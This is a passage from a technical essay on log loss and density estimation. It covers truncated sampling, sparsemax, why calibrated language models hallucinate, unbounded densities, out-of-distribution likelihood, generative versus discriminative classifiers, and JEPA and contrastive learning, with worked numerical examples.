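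Log loss penalizes probability on impossible outcomes only lightly. If an otherwise perfect model puts a share $w$ of its probability on such outcomes, the probability of every real outcome is multiplied by $1-w$, so the loss rises by $-\ln(1-w)$, which is 0.001 nats when $w$ is 0.1%. The penalty is much larger for giving almost no probability to an outcome that does occur. If something happens 0.1% of the time and the model gives it a probability of $10^{-20}$, the expected loss rises by 0.038 nats. If the model gives it zero probability, the expected loss is infinite.

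### Truncated sampling and sparse outputs

Wasted probability matters more when a model generates text, because a long text offers many chances to draw a bad token. If 0.1% of the probability at each step lies on tokens that would ruin the text, a text of 500 tokens has a $0.999^{500}$, or 61%, chance of avoiding them all. The other 39% of texts contain at least one, yet the waste adds only 0.5 nats to the log loss of a whole text. Aboulalaâ puts the share of probability on implausible tokens at a few percent per step. At 3%, practically every text of 500 tokens would contain one. A bad token can also spoil the rest of the text, because the model predicts every later token from a context that includes it.

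Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, demonstrated this with a 5-gram model, which counts the words that followed each sequence of four words. They smoothed the counts with a uniform distribution over all words to avoid zeros. As soon as the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four, it had no counts for the new context either, and its output turned to nonsense. They suggest thinking of a neural language model as a similar mixture:

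$$q(y\mid c)=\lambda\,p(y\mid c)+(1-\lambda)\,u(y\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the context, $p$ is the true distribution, $u$ is close to uniform, and $\lambda$ is close to one. Truncated sampling is meant to undo the smoothing by setting the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero at each step and rescaling the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of them whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 95%.

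Top-p can remove good words too. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%, so a threshold of 95% rules out every other word, including "was". Hewitt and colleagues propose eta-sampling instead, which removes a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold, such as 0.0009, and a second threshold that falls as the entropy of the prediction rises. Eta-sampling therefore keeps many more words than the fixed threshold alone would after "The", where thousands of words are plausible.

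In a comparison on web text, truncation made a large difference, but the choice of truncation method mattered little. The smallest GPT-2 had a Mauve score of 0.59 without truncation, 0.87 with top-p and 0.88 with eta-sampling. For the largest GPT-2, the scores were 0.88, 0.94 and 0.94. Human judges of long documents preferred eta-sampling to top-p by 53% to 40%. However, when the prompt was a list of countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while eta-sampling also allowed wrong answers.

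After truncation, users no longer sample from the distribution that training produced. If truncation removes 3% of a calibrated model's probability at each step, it gives zero probability to about 3% of the tokens that people write. Nearly every 500-token human text would then have infinite log loss. Aboulalaâ reports that chat systems in 2026 normally use top-p with a temperature setting, although several frontier models no longer let users change these settings. Generating good text therefore requires a sampling rule as well as a good density estimate.

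Another approach is to let the model itself output exact zeros, which softmax never does. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$q_j=\max(z_j-\tau,\,0)$$

Sparsemax chooses the threshold $\tau$ so that the probabilities sum to one. For the weather scores of 2, 0 and −1, softmax gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Sparsemax uses $\tau = 1$ and gives 1, 0 and 0.

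If the day turns out cloudy, the log loss is infinite and gives training no usable slope. The Brier loss is finite, but its slope is zero because small changes to the scores leave the probabilities at 1, 0 and 0. Martins and Astudillo designed a loss for sparsemax that avoids both problems. Its slope for each score is the outcome's probability, minus one if that outcome occurred, the same rule Bridle found for softmax with log loss. On the cloudy day the slopes are 1, −1 and 0, so training lowers the score for sun and raises the score for cloud. The expected slopes are all zero only when the model's probabilities are the true ones, so this is still density estimation, but without strict positivity or log loss. However, a single outcome that the model gave zero probability makes its perplexity infinite, so sparse models are hard to compare with others.

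### Calibrated models and invented facts

Truncation removes unlikely tokens, but a false statement can consist entirely of likely ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that good density estimation itself leads a language model to invent facts. They consider arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch, and assume that the training data contain no errors.

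Birthdays illustrate the argument. Imagine that 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training data appear exactly once. By a rule called the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of future statements about birthdays will then be ones that the training data did not contain. A calibrated model must leave about that much probability for unseen statements. But it has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. The general result is

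$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

The small terms shrink as the data set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones.

A model is calibrated in the sense used here if the whole statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same frequency in real text. Calibration on single words would not be enough for the argument, because old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated in that way and mostly produced gibberish. The bound also gives no reason to expect a model to invent references to published articles, which usually appear many times in the data, or to make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules.

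Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why training on log loss tends to produce the calibration that the argument needs. Let $A$ be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Multiply all their probabilities by $s$ and renormalise. If $p(A)$ and $q(A)$ are the total probabilities of the set under the data and the model, the expected log loss becomes

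$$\text{constant}-p(A)\ln s+\ln\big(1+(s-1)\,q(A)\big)$$

At $s=1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $q(A)-p(A)$. If $A$ has probability 70% under the model and 80% under the data, the slope is −0.1, so increasing $s$ slightly would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment therefore ends up with $q(A)$ close to $p(A)$.

The bound also extends to other kinds of error, through a comparison between generation and classification. The classifier is given an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and it labels a statement valid if the model's probability for it is above a threshold. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, if the model is calibrated and errors far outnumber valid statements. The proof applies to any density estimate over texts, so predicting one token at a time is not the cause of the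 errors.

These theorems do not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong, but it would estimate the distribution of text poorly. Real systems also move away from that distribution after their initial training. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

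Giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, almost any model that produces statements outside its training data will hallucinate. If at most a million statements are true and a trillion are unseen, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, then any given unseen statement is false with probability at least 99.9999%. The proof does not use calibration, but it does assume that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. That assumption does not hold for facts that follow a pattern or that a system can look up.

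Making a model less calibrated can reduce how often it hallucinates. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple models on facts about films. The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%. They then repeated some training examples, as few as 5%, to make the models overconfident about known facts. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The result is consistent with Das and Srivastava's theorem if repetition moves probability from new statements to familiar ones.

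*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and Tian, 2025) proves that enough training data of sufficient quality can make hallucinations as rare as one likes, although some inputs will always cause them. It may be impossible to collect that much data for one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows.

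*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration. It seems to disagree with Kalai and Vempala because it defines calibration differently. Hu, Zhang and colleagues compare a model's confidence with how often it is correct, whereas Kalai and Vempala compare its probabilities with how often statements occur. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday can satisfy both definitions by giving each of 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. The falsehood appears when a program draws one of those dates and presents it as fact, without stating its probability.

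The distribution still reveals the uncertainty, since two independent draws would agree only once in 365 attempts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model generated two answers to each of 4,326 factual questions and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a benchmark that counts only right answers would favour guessing. Density estimation can supply the uncertainty, but a separate rule has to determine when the system should answer.

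### Densities without an upper limit

For discrete outcomes, the NLL cannot fall below zero because no probability exceeds one, but for continuous data it can fall without limit because density values can be arbitrarily large.

For instance, one can fit the five temperature readings from earlier (18, 19, 20, 21 and 32 degrees) with two Gaussians of equal weight. The first has a mean of 22 and a variance of 26, and the second is centred exactly on the reading of 32. The total NLL depends on the width of the second:

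| Standard deviation of the second Gaussian | Total NLL (nats) |
|---|---|
| No second Gaussian | 15.24 |
| A thousandth of a degree | 8.25 |
| A millionth of a degree | 1.34 |
| A billionth of a degree | −5.57 |

The loss on each of the other four readings rises by at most $\ln 2$, because the wide Gaussian still covers them. There is no best-fitting model, since a narrower spike always lowers the total loss, and the spike is useless for predicting a reading of 32.1. The earlier clustering example avoided this problem by fixing both standard deviations at 1. Other common remedies are to set a minimum width or penalize narrow components.

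Densities also depend on units. If heights follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.07 metres, the true distribution has an expected log loss of −1.24 nats when the density is per metre and 5.67 when it is per millimetre. Each density is 1,000 times smaller in millimetres, which adds $\ln 1000$, or 6.91 nats, for every dimension of the data. Every model's loss shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, and the KL divergence does not change. But a single log loss means little without its units, and a negative value does not mean the model is especially good.

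Other changes of variable can alter which example has the higher density. If the side of a square is equally likely to be any length up to 2 metres, all squares have the same density per metre of side. Per square metre of area, however, a square with 0.5-metre sides has four times the density of one with 2-metre sides.

Image models have a related problem, which Theis and colleagues describe. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many models treat it as continuous. Such a model can put a narrow spike on every whole number and reach an arbitrarily high likelihood, even on new images. The usual remedy is to add random noise $u$ between 0 and 1 to each value. Let $Q(x)$ be the total probability that the model gives to all the noisy versions of an image $x$. Because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average,

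$$\mathbb{E}_u \ln q(x+u)\;\le\;\ln Q(x)$$

$Q(x)$ is an ordinary probability, so it cannot exceed one, and spikes in the density no longer help. The average log loss on noisy images is an upper bound on the log loss for the original images, and therefore on the code length needed to compress them.

Some data have no ordinary density. Points on a circle are an example, because the circle has no area and any density over the plane gives it a probability of zero. A model with a density can only spread its probability over a band around the circle, and narrowing the band raises the likelihood without limit. This gain can hide other errors. Suppose the points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. A model that is uniform over a band 0.01 wide has an expected log loss of −2.77 nats. A model with a band 0.001 wide that puts 90% of its probability on the left half has a lower loss, −4.56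 nats, although it describes the positions of the points much worse. Adding noise of a known size to the data gives them a density, so narrowing the band no longer raises the likelihood without limit. The problem may affect photographs too, since researchers often assume that images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels.

### Networks that predict their own variance

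Regression networks that predict a width $\sigma(x)$ for each input can exploit unlimited densities as well. If the network reproduces a training value exactly, shrinking $\sigma$ there lowers the loss without limit. Points that the network fits badly cause a different problem. The slope of the Gaussian log loss with respect to the prediction $f$ is

$$\frac{f-y}{\sigma^2}$$

If the network misses two points by 3 degrees and predicts widths of 1 and 3 degrees, the slopes are 3 and 0.33, so the second point has a ninth of the first point's influence on the predictions. This is reasonable if the second point is noisy. Early in training, however, the network may miss it only because it has not yet learned the pattern there. Widening $\sigma$ lowers the loss immediately but also reduces the slope, so the network learns the pattern more slowly and the poor fit can persist.

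Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues described this failure in 2022 and proposed multiplying each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$. The multiplier is treated as a constant when computing slopes, so the slope for the prediction becomes $(f-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. A $\beta$ of 0 gives the original loss, and a $\beta$ of 1 trains the predictions as squared error would. With their recommended value of 0.5, the slopes in the example are 3 and 1. A flexible enough network with enough data would still learn the correct mean and variance, because the method only changes how much each point counts. But unless $\beta$ is 0, no single loss has these slopes, so the method still uses the Gaussian model but is no longer pure NLL training.

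### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

An image model can give a higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to images like it, though one might expect an accurate density to do the opposite. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, from the SVHN collection, than to photographs of the kind they had trained on. This happened with three model designs, including invertible flows.

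A partial explanation is that cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and KL divergence, so unfamiliar images can have a large divergence and still a low loss if their entropy is low enough. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose the model treats each number as an independent Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the familiar images match this exactly, so their KL divergence is zero. If the numbers in the unfamiliar images have the same means but half the standard deviation, their KL divergence is 977 nats, but their entropy is 2,129 nats lower than that of the familiar images, so their log loss is 1,152 nats lower.

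*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) similarly notes that the failure is most common when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data. The high likelihood is correct for compression, because a plain image needs a shorter code, but it does not indicate whether the image is familiar.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offer an explanation based on the typical set, the region that contains nearly all of a model's samples. In the Gaussian example, the image with the highest density is all zeros. Its log density is 1,536 nats above the average for familiar images, but the model would almost never produce a similar image, because samples lie about 55 away from it. The authors therefore use a test that flags new images whose likelihoods are far from the usual values,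 whether higher or lower. The test worked in several of the difficult cases, but it cannot detect unfamiliar images whose likelihoods are ordinary.

Poor model fit may be part of the cause. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends comparing the likelihoods of a model's own samples with those of its training data, since a large gap indicates a bad fit. It also suggests using fewer dimensions and avoiding some convolutional designs for this task until researchers solve the problem.

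Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argued in 2021 that even a perfect density model cannot reliably identify unfamiliar examples, because a change of variable can make familiar examples look improbable or unfamiliar ones probable. Similarly, the density of a square depends on whether one measures its side or its area. In 2024, Hamidreza Kamkari and colleagues proposed that simple images can have a high density but very little total probability, because they occupy a region with few dimensions. They combined the likelihood with an estimate of the number of dimensions around each image. These explanations differ on how much a better-fitting model would help, but under all of them a high likelihood alone is poor evidence that an image is familiar.

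### Likelihood and sample quality

Likelihood is also a poor guide to how realistic a model's samples look. Theis and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture that uses an excellent image model $p$ 1% of the time and produces white noise $n$ the other 99%. For any image,

$$\ln\big(0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,n(x)\big)\;\ge\;\ln p(x)-\ln 100$$

If a mixture draws 99% of its samples from white noise and 1% from a good model, almost every sample is noise, but the log loss is at most 4.61 nats per image higher than the good model's. The losses of different models on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats. Conversely, a model that stores its training images and adds imperceptible noise produces convincing samples but has a very poor likelihood on new images. Replacing the white noise in the mixture with this model would make 99% of the samples look real, and the log loss would still be at most 4.61 nats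 higher than the good model's.

The noisy mixture shows that likelihood does not measure sample quality, but a model with bad samples could still be useful for other tasks. Given a real photograph to classify or complete, the mixture would rely almost entirely on the good model, because white noise would almost never produce that photograph. If the good model's log density is 1,000 nats higher than the noise's, the noise component has a weight of about $10^{-432}$ in the answer.

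Estimating likelihood from samples can be equally misleading. When a model's likelihood is too hard to compute, researchers have sometimes estimated it by placing a small Gaussian on each of the model's samples and measuring the density of test images under the resulting mixture. A higher score is supposed to be better, but Theis and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, this method gave 313 nats to samples from a simple clustering model and 243 to samples from the true distribution.

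The conflict between likelihood and sample quality is usually milder in practice than in these constructed cases. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that image models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FID, which measures how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones. But among models with similar likelihoods, the paper's own model had the best likelihood and the best FID.

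## Is it worth modelling the inputs as well as the answers?

Almost all the information in a labelled photograph is in the image rather than the label. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and a model that needs 2.5 bits for each has a log loss of about 7,700 bits on the image. A label with ten possible values contains at most 3.3 bits of information. If one model has to predict both, reducing its loss on the pixels by 0.1% lowers the total loss by more than predicting the label perfectly could.

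The total is the joint log loss. Discriminative learning minimises only the part for the answer, $-\log q(y\mid x)$. A generative classifier also models the inputs, usually by estimating how common each label is and how inputs with that label are distributed. It then classifies with Bayes' rule:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y)\,q(x\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}q(y')\,q(x\mid y')}$$

Modelling the inputs has no effect on the answers if separate parameters control the two parts of the loss, as in the earlier barometer example. If the parts share parameters, modelling the inputs can make the answers worse. Naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, assumes that the features of an input are independent among inputs with the same label. Suppose the town buys a second barometer that always agrees with the first. Both fall on 40 days out of 100. It rains on 30 of those 40 days and on 6 of the other 60. Each barometer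 falls on 83% of rainy days and 16% of dry ones, and naive Bayes counts the two readings as separate evidence. When both fall, it gives rain a 94% chance instead of the correct 75%.

Logistic regression is the discriminative counterpart of naive Bayes. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Because it is trained only to predict rain, it can halve each barometer's weight and give exactly 75%. Its total log loss on rain is 42.0 nats, compared with 54.4 for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes could also give 75% with other parameter values, but those values would give the wrong frequency for falling barometers, which would raise the joint loss.

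### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised solving a classification problem directly, without solving a more general problem first. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, argued that a generative classifier can still do better when data are scarce. They compared naive Bayes with logistic regression because both check whether a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold. The two methods differ only in how they choose the weights.

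With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error rate no higher than naive Bayes does, because it finds the best rule of the form both methods use. The proof assumes that training directly minimises the number of errors.

Naive Bayes can approach its own final error rate with far fewer examples. With $n$ yes-or-no features and two labels, it estimates $2n$ frequencies, such as the share of rainy days on which a barometer falls. Each is an average over the $m$ examples with that label, and the chance that it is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. The chance that any of them is that far wrong is therefore at most

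$$4n\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$$

To keep this below 5% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, naive Bayes needs $50\ln(80n)$ examples of each label. That is about 450 for 100 features and 680 for 10,000. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, and in the worst case the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to $n$.

Accurate frequencies do not guarantee accurate decisions, because naive Bayes adds up $n$ terms whose errors can accumulate. Ng and Jordan show that the logarithmic result holds if the sum rarely lands close to the threshold. This is plausible when a fixed share of the features carry information about the label, since the total evidence then grows with the number of features.

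Ng and Jordan (2002) compared naive Bayes, which models the inputs as well as the answers, with logistic regression, which models only the answers given the inputs. They used 15 small public data sets, including medical records, handwritten digits and votes in Congress, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. As their theory predicted, naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number grew. The exceptions were mostly data sets too small to show what would happen with more examples.

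### How much data a correct model saves

In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron had asked how much a model of the inputs helps when it is correct. Suppose the inputs in each of two classes follow a Gaussian distribution, with different means but the same spread and correlations. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates both Gaussians and applies Bayes' rule. Logistic regression estimates only the probability of the class given the input. Both approach the lowest possible error rate, so Efron compared how quickly their excess errors shrink. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reprint these figures for equally common classes:

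| Distance between the means (standard deviations) | Lowest possible error rate | Efficiency of logistic regression relative to LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 |

An efficiency of 0.641 means LDA needs about 641 examples to do as well as logistic regression with 1,000. The gap widens as the distance between the classes grows, because more of the examples become easy to classify. Once logistic regression gives an example's correct label a probability of 99.9%, the slope of the log loss with respect to the score is only about 0.001, so the example has almost no further influence on the fit. LDA still uses that example to estimate the mean of its class.

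Efron's saving is a constant factor, far smaller than the difference between $n$ and $\log n$. Ng and Jordan explain that Efron's version of LDA estimates the correlations between all the features. For 100 features, it estimates 5,050 variances and covariances, whereas naive Bayes estimates only 100 variances. Efron also assumed that the Gaussian model was correct, in which case logistic regression can never overtake LDA.

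Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, repeated the experiments on the 15 data sets and found the predicted pattern in 11 of them, with each method ahead at a different training size. They then simulated data with two features. When the data matched LDA's assumptions, LDA did best at every training size. When the data were strongly skewed, logistic regression generally did better, and they found no convincing evidence that the generative method learned faster. They concluded that the choice between the methods depends on how much one trusts the model of the inputs.

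Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, also corrected the theory by proving the logarithmic and linear results for logistic regression trained on log loss, as it is in practice, and for any fixed number of classes. One assumption is that a linear classifier can come close to the lowest possible log loss. They also trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on the outputs of seven existing vision networks. Naive Bayes approached its own final error faster in every test, but had the lower error on small training sets in only about half of them. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, likewise found that the pattern varies between types of transformer used to classify text.

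### Conditional training as a different model

Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, argues that training on $\log q(y\mid x)$ is still maximum likelihood on the joint distribution, but for a larger model. This model has two independent copies of the original parameters:

$$q(x,y)=q(y\mid x,\theta)\,q(x\mid\theta')$$

In the barometer example, $\theta'$ describes how often the barometers fall and $\theta$ predicts rain. Because the two copies can differ, $\theta$ can give the correct 75% without worsening the description of the barometers. The larger model is more flexible, but its parameters are more uncertain, which is consistent with naive Bayes often doing better on small data sets.

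Minka's argument reconciles discriminative learning with the claim that negative log-likelihood is a universal training objective, but it gives no reason to model the inputs. Predictions of the answers don't depend on $\theta'$, the parameters of the input model, so they would be the same if $\theta'$ were fitted badly or not at all.

A prior can link the two copies by favouring similar values of $\theta$ and $\theta'$ without forcing them to be equal. Inputs without labels then improve $\theta'$ and, through it, $\theta$. Bishop and Lasserre (2007) use such priors to blend generative and discriminative learning. In the earlier clustering example, a generative model found two groups in the measurements 1, 2, 4 and 5, and one labelled example from each group would be enough to name them. A purely discriminative model would learn nothing from the four unlabelled measurements.

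### Image generators as classifiers

Generative image classifiers were long limited by poor models of images. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, are much better. The network is trained to predict the random noise $\varepsilon$ added to an image, given the noisy image $x_t$ and a label or caption $y$.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used such networks to classify images without any further training. Their method adds noise to a photograph, runs the network with each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error:

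$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y)\|^2$$

With suitable weights for the noise levels, this error is an upper bound on the log loss of the image given the label. Choosing the label with the smallest error therefore approximates Bayes' rule when all labels are equally common.

A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, classified 79.1% of test photographs correctly. Two standard discriminative networks, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, scored 77.7% and 81.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier discriminative network had misclassified, the diffusion model scored 30.2% and the best of seven discriminative networks scored 20.8%. This selection may favour a model whose mistakes differ from the earlier network's. On two other test sets that differ from the training data, the diffusion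 model showed no unusual advantage.

The method is slow. It ran the network 250 times for each of the 1,000 categories, or 250,000 times per photograph, whereas a discriminative network runs once. With Stable Diffusion, a larger text-to-image model, classifying one ImageNet photograph took about 1,000 seconds even when the program discarded unlikely categories early. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) reports that discarding categories early and reusing the same noise for every label can together reduce the computation by a factor of up to 1,000. Even then, the method typically needs tens of predictions per label.

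The classifier was also less accurate when it approximated the likelihood more closely. The 79.1% came from weighting every noise level equally, and accuracy fell to 74.0% with the weights that give the bound on log loss. The comparison somewhat favours equal weights, because the network was trained with them. But we would also expect this result if much of an image's likelihood depends on details that have little to do with its category.

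### Shortcuts

Those extra details may still be useful in training. A discriminative network often relies on a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the label without determining it. In the Waterbirds data set, most water birds appear in front of water, so a network can classify most of them by the background and then fail on a water bird on land.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained both kinds of classifier from scratch on five data sets, using diffusion models for images and a language model for text. The hard cases in this table are the group with the lowest accuracy, data from new conditions, or both, depending on the data set. All numbers are the percentage of correct answers.

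| | Discriminative, ordinary test | Generative, ordinary test | Discriminative, hard cases | Generative, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour in portraits) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

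The generative classifiers also beat three discriminative methods designed to counter shortcuts, though sometimes narrowly. On CelebA, balancing the classes raised the accuracy of discriminative classifiers on the hard cases to 68.9%. The image generators had far more parameters than the discriminative networks, but making those networks larger did not improve their results.

The explanation resembles the reason for LDA's efficiency. Once the network can give the correct label a probability of 99% from the background alone, the slope of the log loss is close to zero and training does little to make the network use the bird's shape, whereas a generative model still has to account for the bird. In the experiment on comments, the slopes for typical examples quickly vanished in the discriminative network but not in the generative one.

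Modelling the inputs was not enough by itself. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained the same language model on comments in three ways:

| Training task | Ordinary test | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the text | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Predict the text, then the label | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Predict the text from the label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Predicting the text and then the label trains on the full joint likelihood, but it did not help with the hard cases. Predicting the text from the label did help, though it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 12 percentage points. This second method trains on the same joint distribution except for the label frequencies, which account for at most one bit per comment. By the chain rule, the two orders are equivalent for a perfect model, so the difference must come from what a real network learns in each order. Part of the gap here comes from the choice of network,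 since a different type of discriminative network, used in the main comparison, reached 53.3% on the hard cases.

In simulated data with over 1,000 features, one feature determined the label reliably, another (the shortcut) agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. LDA lost its advantage when the researchers made the reliable feature four times as variable, and it then did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and hard cases.

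### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Engineers can also model the inputs first, by training a network on unlabelled data, and then train a small classifier on its representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from each input. This uses the information in the inputs, which is far greater than that in the labels. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 contain at most 166,000 bits, while the pixels, at 2.5 bits per value, contain 384 million.

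The computer scientist Yann LeCun considers most of those bits a distraction. In a video of a windy street, nobody can predict the position of every leaf, and few tasks depend on it, but the leaves still contribute to the log loss. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network encodes the visible part of an image or video, and another encodes the hidden part. A third predicts the hidden part's representation from the visible part's. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual representations, so the encoders can omit the leaves' positions. Designers also have to prevent the collapse described earlier, in which every input gets the same representation.

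LeCun (2022), in *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence*, also objects to likelihood itself. If the data lie on a thin surface, like the earlier points on a circle, minimising the NLL pushes the model towards an infinitely deep and narrow canyon in the energy. Preventing this takes an extra constraint to keep the energy smooth, and LeCun asks why one would then use a probabilistic model. One answer is that the model can still be trained by likelihood if noise is added to the data, the remedy described earlier.

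A JEPA cannot be trained simply by minimizing the NLL of its representations. Densities depend on units, so the encoder could lower the NLL by shrinking every representation. An invertible flow corrects for this with a determinant term, but a JEPA's encoder is not invertible because it is meant to discard information.

Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun tested in 2024 whether the parts of an image that matter for reconstruction also matter for recognition. They split small photographs into components, ordered by how much each contributes to the variation in pixel values. A classifier given only the top components, with 90% of the variation, was right 45% of the time, while one given only the bottom components, with 20% of the variation, was right 55% of the time. A model trained on squared reconstruction error learns the largest components first, so it learns the features most useful for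 recognition last. Balestriero and LeCun also proved that hiding parts of the image can reduce this mismatch, while adding Gaussian noise does not.

The experiment is stronger evidence against squared error than against likelihood in general. Suppose a network halves the variance of its errors on two components, from 100 to 50 on the first and from 1 to 0.5 on the second. The squared error falls by 50 on the first and 0.5 on the second. With a Gaussian model that learns a separate width for each component, the log loss falls by $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or 0.35 nats, on both. This removes the bias towards large components without adding one towards the components useful for recognition.

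Several JEPA systems performed well in 2025. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects in laboratories that had supplied no training data. Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards a Gaussian distribution. A linear classifier trained on its representations scored 79% on ImageNet. These results show that the approach works, but they do not isolate the effect of the loss. VL-JEPA, from December 2025, allows a more direct comparison. It answers questions about images by predicting a representation of the answer instead of its tokens. With the same image encoder and training data, it outperformed next-token training while using half as many trainable parameters.

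Predicting raw data can also produce useful features. In 2020 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a transformer with log loss to predict an image's pixels one at a time. A linear classifier on its representations scored 96.3% on CIFAR-10. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) describes Pixio, which learned from two billion web images by reconstructing hidden pixels. At similar scales, it matched or beat DINOv3, a leading system that predicts representations, on tasks such as estimating depth and controlling robots. The largest success of generative pretraining is in language, where next-token prediction gives models features useful for many tasks. Text may suit this method better than images do because people leave most irrelevant detail out of what they write.

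### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning also avoids predicting pixels, but its usual loss, InfoNCE, is a negative log-likelihood. A program takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and $N$ candidates, such as captions. One candidate belongs to $x$ and the others come from random examples. The network gives each pair a score $s$, and the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(x,y_j)}}$$

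where $y_i$ is the true match. This is the ordinary log loss of a softmax classifier whose label is the position of the match. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate is the match is proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, so the best score is the logarithm of that ratio, plus any amount that depends only on $x$.

In the barometer example, the chance of rain is 75% when the barometer falls and 36% overall, a ratio of 2.08. For dry weather, the chances are 25% and 64%, a ratio of 0.39. If the candidates for a day with a falling barometer are "rain" and "dry", the best model therefore gives "rain" a probability of 84%. The network learns how much the barometer changes the chance of rain without learning how common rain is.

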